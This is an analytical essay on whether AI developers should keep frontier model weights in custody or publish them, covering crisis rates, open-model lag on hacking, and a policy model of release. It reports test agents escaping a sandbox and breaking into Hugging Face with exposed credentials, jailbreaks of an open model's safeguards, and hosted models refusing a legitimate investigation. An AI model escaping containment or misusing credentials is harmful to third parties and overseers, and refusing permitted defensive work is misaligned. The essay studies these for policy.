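The obvious estimate is one in 20, or 5% a year, but a single event could easily have been none or two. A common method treats crises as arriving at random at some constant rate (a Poisson process) and starts from a deliberately vague assumption about that rate, known as the Jeffreys prior. In effect this adds half an event to the count:

Estimated yearly rate = (events + ½) ÷ company-years

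For one event in 20 company-years, the estimate is 1.5 ÷ 20, or 7.5% a year. The same method gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 1% and 20%. Five companies would have roughly a 22% chance of at least one such crisis in the next five years if the rate is 1%, and a 99% chance if it is 20%.

Other definitions give other answers.

| What counts as an event | Known events in 20 company-years | Estimated yearly rate | 90% range |
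|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of a leading model's weights | 0 | 2.5% | 0.01% to 10% |
| Leadership crisis | 1 | 7.5% | 1% to 20% |
| Government action that cuts off a company's customers | 2 | 12.5% | 3% to 28% |
| Any of these, the LLaMA leak or a secret change to Grok | 6 | 32.5% | 15% to 56% |

The two government actions are the February order to federal agencies and the export controls that interrupted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer. Both hit the same company and came from the same administration, so they are hardly independent. (At a rate of 32.5%, some years would contain more than one event, and the chance of at least one is about 28%.)

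The estimate in the last row is 13 times the estimate in the first. Someone could therefore make custodians look safe by counting only confirmed thefts, or hopeless by counting everything, without getting a fact wrong. The estimates also depend on which companies are included. Adding 20 company-years from Chinese developers with no known leadership crisis would halve the estimate for such crises to under 4%, but a crisis at a Chinese developer might not become public.

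The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. OpenAI's board and legal structure have changed, which may have made another boardroom revolt less likely, so an average over the whole period may overstate that danger. The average may also understate the current danger from outside, because models have become far more valuable to thieves and governments, and four of the six events in the table's last row happened in 2025 or 2026.

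### From crisis to harm

The rate at which companies fail also differs from the rate of leaks, lock-outs or captures. During OpenAI's five-day crisis, ChatGPT kept running, and no weights are known to have escaped. But it was a near miss for lock-out, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, customers might have lost the service or had to deal with a new custodian they had not chosen.

Whether the episode was also a capture depends on which side one takes. The board existed to stop investors and managers from using the company for their own ends, and an investor, the managers and the staff defeated it. But nobody has shown that they then used a model for something the old board would have forbidden. The episode is not reassuring by Pauly and Sagan's test for near misses, because the board was the planned safeguard and the crisis ended when the board gave in.

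The Pentagon dispute led to a lock-out, although the government imposed it on its own employees. The health department disabled Claude and told staff to look for alternatives, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. Both departments could use other companies' models, so the harm was limited. In the same dispute, the government tried to dictate how a custodian's model would be used, and the custodian resisted, at least for Claude. The break-ins during tests were leaks of dangerous use, but the damage was apparently modest. LLaMA is the only clear case among these five companies of weights escaping for good. Its release caused no known catastrophic harm, mainly because the model could not do much.

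The record therefore contains failures of every kind but no disaster. This is too little evidence to conclude that crises rarely turn into disasters. There has been only one leadership crisis, and it led to no known leak. The same kind of estimate, based on that one case, puts the chance that the next leadership crisis will lead to a leak anywhere between about 0.2% and 77%.

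## How long custody delays others, and what release adds to attack and defence

Custody only delays others, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts, whom it delays and what people do with the model once they get it.

### How far behind open models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest needed only a general technical background, while the hardest would normally take someone with over ten years in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

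AISI also put the models into a simulated company network of about 20 computers and counted how many of an attack's 32 steps they completed without human help. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been a leading model for hacking.

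GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind on short tasks and up to seven on the long one. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company. AISI may also have slightly underrated the open models, because it did not tune its set-up for them. More importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI has recorded.

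Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, likened it to Mythos Preview for building exploits. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the research group Epoch AI also found a short lag. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The jump in April apparently did not give closed models a much longer lead than usual.

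Estimates of general ability vary more. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the longest tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, which means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. But it found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends fitted to so few models often don't continue.

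The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026; Z.ai is Zhipu's international name) found the model level with a closed model from February in hacking ability and with one from December 2025 in overall ability.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
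| CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares scores on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. CAISI saw signs of this with GLM-5.2. Zhipu had rated the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

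The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it drops when somebody publishes a strong open model and then grows by a day each day until the next one. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the release of the first public closed model with the same score. On that method Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December the lag for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

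All these estimates start from the day a closed model reached the public. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that came out four months after the launch is seven months behind the company's first internal use. The longer lag is the relevant one for questions about capture.

### Why some people wait longer than others

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. Other ways include stealing the model, training one, copying a hosted model by training on its answers (distillation), buying access through an intermediary who hides the buyer's identity, and using a model published by a foreign company. Someone with several of these options gets the capability through whichever is fastest. An intelligence service that steals a model's weights does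 not have to wait for an open equivalent, whereas a hospital with two computer technicians may take years to start using one after it appears.

Within one route, by contrast, an attacker has to wait for the last thing it needs. A criminal group that downloads a model also needs chips and somebody who can run it. It may not need the best model, though. Commey defines a substitute by the task, and a model that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out a long break-in. AISI's results for V4-Pro fit this, since the model was five months behind on short tasks but further behind on the simulated network.

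A weaker model may also be good enough because an attacker can afford to run it many times. At the prices AISI used, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help if each failure is partly bad luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

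Commey's main worry is that well-resourced attackers have more of these routes than ordinary defenders do. If so, custody could hold up the hospital longer than the gang that wants to attack it. He does not conclude that developers should therefore publish, because release also helps opportunists, who would otherwise have had no route at all. (How fast each group finds a substitute is an input to his calculation of which policy is best.)

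### Kimi K3 and the chip rule

Moonshot shortened everyone's wait by publishing Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted version. But as Commey notes about this release, each user gets access only when both the weights and whatever else they need are available, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 accelerators.

People with less hardware have to wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. High hardware requirements therefore delay a defender with little money or a lone attacker more than an organised gang, which can rent a server.

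By contrast, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

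Releasing open models less often would lengthen their average lag, even if each one were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose an open model is three months behind when it comes out, and the next, also three months behind, follows six months later. Between the two releases, the lag grows from three months to nine, and averages six. If the next model takes a year, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine.

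The real effect would probably be smaller, because Moonshot is only one of several open developers. The rule should slow its Chinese competitors too, but it does not stop Amazon from publishing. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out on 1 December. If American companies keep publishing models about six months behind the frontier, slowing Chinese developers cannot make the wait much longer than that.

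### Measuring what a release adds

When a developer publishes a model, the relevant harm is the harm that would not have happened otherwise, which researchers call marginal risk. Suppose a gang has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital using ordinary tools, 30% using the best existing open model and 34% using a new one. The marginal risk of publishing the new model is the increase of four percentage points over the existing model, rather than the 24 points over ordinary tools.

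Zhang points out that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. If the baseline includes a hosted model that only skilled attackers can jailbreak, a release adds little for those attackers and so will look harmless for everyone. The method can also miss a gradual increase. If ten releases each add four points, the gang's chances rise by 40 points, although no single release looks very dangerous.

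The most direct way to measure the added risk is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group a model, limit another to what is already available, and compare how well each does a task. Such trials are slow, and nobody can run a realistic one for a biological attack, so developers rely mostly on tests of the model itself.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high"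 danger level.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss could add somewhat to what open models could do in biology, but released it anyway.

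This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refused bad requests, since an attacker can train those refusals away. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could monitor and block o3's users, while a published model gives an attacker nearly the same skill without those controls. A test on which several models score close to human experts is also poor at showing which would be most useful in a laboratory. The comparison covers only the training methods of 2025, and people can keep applying new ones to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

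### Leaving the dangerous material out

Developers can also try to keep a skill out of the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

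One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and keep trying when an approach fails. Moonshot's customers pay for those same skills. Removing a recipe for a pathogen might work better, because a model is less likely to reconstruct specialised facts from general ability. In either case, anyone with the weights can restore the missing material by fine-tuning. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score in a competitive market, but K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

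Refusals do less to prevent misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal aim. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude. Neither result required modifying the weights.

### Open models in attacks

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, reports a test of what a hacker with limited resources could do with GLM-5.3. It focuses on the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a repair in its source code and users receiving it. The repair shows where the flaw was, so a skilled attacker can exploit the flaw against people who do not have the update yet.

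GLM-5.3 built a web page for each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing for each successful attack cost about $1,000, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in all, including the work of setting up a realistic test. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

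The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. The experiment by Ament and colleagues shows that an open model makes it easier to carry out an attack that used to require rare expertise or special access to a closed model. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

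Documented crimes are much scarcer, although the attackers in the South Korean bank breaches reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The security practitioner Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees good evidence that criminals use AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and run parts of their attacks. As of September, he had seen no rise in the use of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. He guessed that flaws several years old still worked well enough for criminals.

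Lambert went further at about the same time, writing that even if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. A flood of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He decided that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

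A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and defenders may have found many of October's flaws by searching harder. As Lambert notes about the Firefox experiment, an attacker who has an exploit still has to get people to visit the page. But seeing few attacks in the first month or two after a release is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

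### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents in 2026 came from a closed model during its developer's tests. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

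On 8 July, agents began using a flaw in a service inside the sandbox to reach the internet. They found passwords and other credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to solve their test problems. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to the research model and says the company missed early signals that could have led to a faster response.

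Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, after its own AI tools picked out a pattern among routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which model ran them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that the two events were probably connected, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

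The investigators had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. That meant giving a model large amounts of genuine attack code. The hosted models they tried first, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Their filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

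Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes, and the stolen credentials in the evidence never had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

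One case is enough to show that filters meant for attackers can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open model can do the work instead. CAISI had rated the open model, GLM-5.2, well below the leading closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to sort through the evidence.

The case does not show how often this happens or how much damage the open model prevented. The main break-in was over before the company published its account, and the investigators might have finished their work by hand a few days later. The case is also weak evidence about smaller organisations, because Hugging Face has its own chips and knows open models better than almost anyone. A reader of its post asked what firms with less hardware should do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four desktop AI computers, but neither had tested whether that setup would be enough in a real attack.

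Supporters of custody can argue that if Anthropic had already vetted Hugging Face's security team and given it a model with looser filters, the team might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a vetting programme has to approve defenders before an emergency, and it will always miss some. The intruder did not need open weights. Its developer had the only copy of the model and still failed to contain the agents.

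### Who gets the defensive benefit

Custody can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software after Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later, so these defenders had a head start. Anthropic is describing the success of its own programme, but an open release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

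Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can use the flaws. After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a repair, test it and deliver it to users. The Firefox experiment suggests that a hurried repair programme can help attackers, because each published fix shows them where to look. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built its exploits in under two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which does not restrict access to models and would help whichever release policy developers choose.

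Organisations outside the selected group benefit more from open weights, if they can use them. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of good tools rather than the models' ability. About a quarter of developers named the cost of computing as an obstacle, and similar shares named security concerns and maintenance. Security teams probably face the same obstacles, though the survey was not about them.

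Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the methods that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety group SaferAI calls that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right that a good defence can be copied as easily as a model. But if criminals still get in through years-old flaws, as Sanabria says, many organisations have not installed existing updates, and a model that finds new flaws will not help them much until they do.

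## Putting custodian failure and proliferation in one calculation

Commey turns the worry that custody may delay defenders longer than attackers into a formula, which also counts misuse by opportunists and irreversible losses. The numbers are illustrative, not drawn from data, so they aren't enough to decide what a company should do. But we can use them to calculate how bad a custodian's failure would have to be to change the answer.

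### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a company that already has a useful but dangerous model and compares four policies. Under controlled access, the company acts as the model's custodian. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model at once, and the company publishes the weights after a set time. Under the other two policies, the company publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards trained into the model or with almost none.

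The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as an intelligence service or an organised gang, look for a substitute if the company withholds its model. Opportunists use whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from banks to volunteers who maintain free software.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute good enough for the task. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, the attackers' rate is 0.95, an average wait of about 13 months, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, about 17 months. The rates of separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.5 through theft and 0.45 through foreign releases has a total rate of 0.95.

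The score of each policy is:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I

b is the yearly benefit to ordinary users from things like privacy, competition and control over their own copy. H(t) is the yearly harm, and I is a one-time loss, such as the lasting damage from being unable to recall a published model. The discount rate ρ makes later effects count for less. At the baseline rate of 0.35, harm a year from now counts for 70% as much as harm today. Yearly harm grows with the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and grows faster as the gap widens. Misuse by opportunists adds to this harm.

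### When delay helps attackers

If a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it, the discounted time it has the substitute is e^(−ρT)/ρ. The average over all possible waiting times is:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

This always increases with λ, so withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. With the baseline numbers, attackers get 2.09 discounted years out of a possible 2.86 and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

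The same rates determine whom a release helps most. After a year of controlled access, there is a 39% chance that attackers still have no substitute and a 50% chance that defenders have none, so a release adds somewhat more to defenders' capability. If defenders got substitutes faster than attackers, a release would help attackers more. In one of Commey's examples, with a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'. Opportunists gain nearly the full capability in either case.

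For this reason, faster attackers don't by themselves justify publishing. Commey uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in a straight line with capability, to find how fast they would have to be. Suppose first that attackers could never find a substitute, and calculate how much worse release would be than control. Then divide that by the harm attackers would do if they had the model from the first day onwards. If the result, θ, lies between 0 and 1, release becomes the better policy once the attackers' rate exceeds:

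λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. For release to be better at θ = 0.75, they would have to find one within about 11 months, and at θ = 0.9, within about four months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly attackers would find a substitute, because opportunists and irreversible losses do too much damage. If θ is zero or less, release is better even if attackers have no substitute. The threshold falls when many independent defenders can use the model for protection, because release then helps them more.

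### A head start for defenders

Security researchers already use a similar delay for individual flaws. By convention they tell the software's maker first and the public 90 days later, so that users have time to install a fix. A defender-first window applies the idea to a whole model. It gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey's probability of success is:

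P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year, the first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%. The window therefore succeeds about 11% of the time. An unlimited window would raise this only to 11.1%, because the attackers usually finish first. With the baseline rates, where defenders need less than five months and attackers more than a year, a 1.72-year window succeeds 72% of the time.

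Data from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview in April, give a rough estimate of μ. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). On average, about 3,000 reported flaws were waiting during those five months, and maintainers fixed 532, a rate of roughly 0.4 a year per waiting flaw. If attackers need four months on average, about the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time, as in Commey's pessimistic example.

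The rate of 0.4 is too low for companies that repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, while several volunteer maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow its reports down. The count also misses some unannounced patches, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a company total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, but that total counts discoveries, not repairs. Even a patch protects only the users who install it, so 0.4 is too high as a measure of protection.

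The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where Patrick Garrity compares 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with 37,966 findings. This comparison understates how fast maintainers work, because many of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Garrity's stronger evidence is that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, almost all of them since September. He had warned that other people would find flaws still waiting in the queue, and some of those people could be attackers.

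*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a rival mathematical model. It treats each flaw as a race in which defenders must get a tested patch to users, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model at once speeds up both, but attackers have less to do. In the paper's calculation, moving everyone from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 a week and leaves defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first helps them considerably, and the best head start is about 168 days.

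Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes. A 168-day window from the launch of Glasswing would have lasted until late September, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. The 168-day figure also depends on an assumed cost of waiting and on success rates estimated by a panel of AI personas. The best window is half as long if defenders have one flaw to fix instead of two. Some head start is still justified under most of these changes, but its best length varies.

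### What Commey's numbers give

With the baseline values, the defender-first window scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The totals below are Commey's, and their components are calculated with the same formulas.

| Policy | Ordinary benefits | Harm from capable attackers | Opportunists' misuse | Irreversible loss and cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
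| Window of 1.72 years | +0.75 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | +0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | +0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | +1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.955 |

Controlled access prevents nearly all misuse by opportunists but does badly against capable attackers, who find substitutes in about a year while few defenders have good tools. Unrestricted weights do better against capable attackers but worse against opportunists. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunists' misuse and make defenders only 13% less effective, so adding them helps even though experts can remove them.

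The ranking depends heavily on the first column. If published models brought ordinary users no more benefit than controlled access does, controlled access would come first at −1.459, ahead of safeguarded publication at about −1.85. Someone could accept Commey's whole account of attack and defence and still prefer custody if they placed less value on privacy, competition and local control. The length of the winning window means little, because Commey capped it at two years.

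Commey also ran the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These percentages are shares of points in a region whose edges Commey chose. They are not probabilities that a policy is right, because there is no evidence that reality is equally likely to lie anywhere in that region. The share for controlled access drops to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rises to 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The window's lead is also less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

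Controlled access's share of wins depends more on opportunists' misuse than on attackers' speed. It wins 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunists' misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls only from 25.3% with the slowest quarter of attackers to 12.9% with the fastest. Someone deciding whether to publish may therefore learn more from an estimate of how much damage unskilled people would do than from another measurement of how quickly a foreign intelligence service catches up.

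### The cost of a custodian's failure

In the baseline, Commey counts lasting losses against both kinds of open release but sets the equivalent loss from a custodian's failure at zero, as the table shows for controlled access. This is a strong assumption. The 2,048 combinations vary this loss from 0 to 0.65. Controlled access wins 25.8% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7% in the highest, so custodian failure affects its share of wins about as much as the speed of attackers does.

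A failure rate can be turned into such a loss. As an illustration, suppose crises at a custodian arrive at a yearly rate κ, and the first one does damage L, averaged over mild and severe crises and valued at the time it happens. The probability density for a first crisis at time t is κe^(−κt), and discounting multiplies the damage by e^(−ρt). Adding up over all times gives:

Expected discounted loss = Lκ / (κ + ρ)

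With κ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.35, this is 0.05L/0.40, or 0.125L. In the baseline, safeguarded publication overtakes the best defender-first window when the expected loss passes about 0.11, because the company is also a custodian until the window closes. Controlled access falls to last place at about 0.50. The table converts these thresholds into losses per crisis, using leadership-crisis rates within the 1% to 20% range that the companies' record suggests.

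| Crises per year | Expected loss | L at which immediate safeguarded release becomes best | L at which controlled access becomes worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028L | 3.9 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.125L | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| 7.5% | 0.176L | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.364L | 0.30 | 1.4 |

Commey puts the irreversible loss from safeguarded publication at 0.38. At a 5% crisis rate, the average crisis would have to cause a little over twice that loss for immediate release to be the best policy. At a 20% rate, it would have to cause a loss slightly below 0.38.

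Most crises do far less harm than that. OpenAI's five-day crisis in 2023 did its users almost none. If only one crisis in a hundred led to a lasting capture and the rest did no harm, that capture would have to cause a loss of 86 units, over 200 times the irreversible loss from publishing, for the average to reach 0.86. Someone who thinks a captured model could end democracy in a large country may accept that figure, while someone who expects a few months of scandal won't. The uncertainty about L is much greater than the twentyfold uncertainty about κ, and more company-years of data will do little to reduce it.

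The formula counts only the first crisis. If custody continues and each new crisis does the same damage, the expected loss is Lκ/ρ. At a 5% rate this is 0.143L, only slightly more than before, but at 20% it is 0.571L.

Commey's rate for attackers already includes theft, so adding the whole harm from a stolen model to L would count some of that harm twice. L should cover capture, lock-out and any lasting damage from a leak that the attackers' rate leaves out.

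### What the calculation leaves out

Commey treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, which rules out shared events. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. After such a release, the advantage goes to whoever can use the model first. Custodians can also fail together. A government order suspending several companies would cut off defenders at all of them, perhaps during an attack, and neither κ nor the two waiting times reflects this.

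The calculation also includes only one company, so no rival can check a captured holder. Suppose a second company with an equally strong model would reduce the average damage of a crisis from 1 to 0.25. Two companies have twice as many crises, so κ rises from 5% to 10%, but the expected loss still falls from 0.125 to about 0.06. The defender-first window would then be better than immediate release again. But the second company would also give thieves another target, and a higher λ for attackers could cancel part of the gain.

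The high discount rate favours custody when the feared loss is far away. At 0.35, harm in ten years counts for only 3% of harm today, and harm that continues forever counts for less than three years' worth. That rate may suit a hacking model that will be obsolete in two years, but it makes little sense for a regime that uses a captured model to stay in power for decades. With a 5% crisis rate, lowering ρ to 0.05 raises the expected loss from an eighth of L to half of L. The turning points above would also move, since every other term depends on ρ. Commey counts the irreversible loss from publication as occurring on the day of release, so discounting does not reduce it when release is immediate.

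Adding the losses may also fail when they are very large. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot judge each in isolation. Even if preventing each one is worth its cost, preventing all of them may not be. A policy on releasing models affects the chances of both an engineered pandemic and a captured government, so an estimate for one depends partly on what people do about the other.

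### Why a company's choice can differ from the public's

The formula ranks policies for society as a whole, but a company decides whether to publish its model. In Commey's account, the company weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears. Suppose that share is 10%. If publishing would earn the company $20 million and cause $100 million of harm, the company bears $10 million of the harm, so it publishes. If publishing would instead prevent $100 million of harm from break-ins at hospitals but cost the company $20 million in subscriptions, the company avoids only $10 million of harm to itself, so it doesn't publish.

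So a company can err by keeping a model private or by publishing it. Keeping it private protects the company's subscription income, its data about how customers use the model, and customers' dependence on the company, even if attackers already have something just as good. Publishing can win users, set a technical standard or make a competitor's product worthless, while misuse harms people outside the company.

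A company's market position affects which error is more likely. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds, using an economic model, that a large lead over open competitors favours keeping a model closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that, according to some observers, companies became more secretive just as their models became commercially valuable. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their models closed, which safety might also require, so their restraint is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A company that is behind has the opposite incentive, so its willingness to publish is equally weak evidence that publishing is safe.

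The length of a defender-first window has the same problem. Landolt and colleagues warn that a company may choose too short a window because waiting costs it money. That applies to a company that earns nothing until the general release, but one that sells hosted access in the meantime may want to keep the weights private for longer than defenders need.

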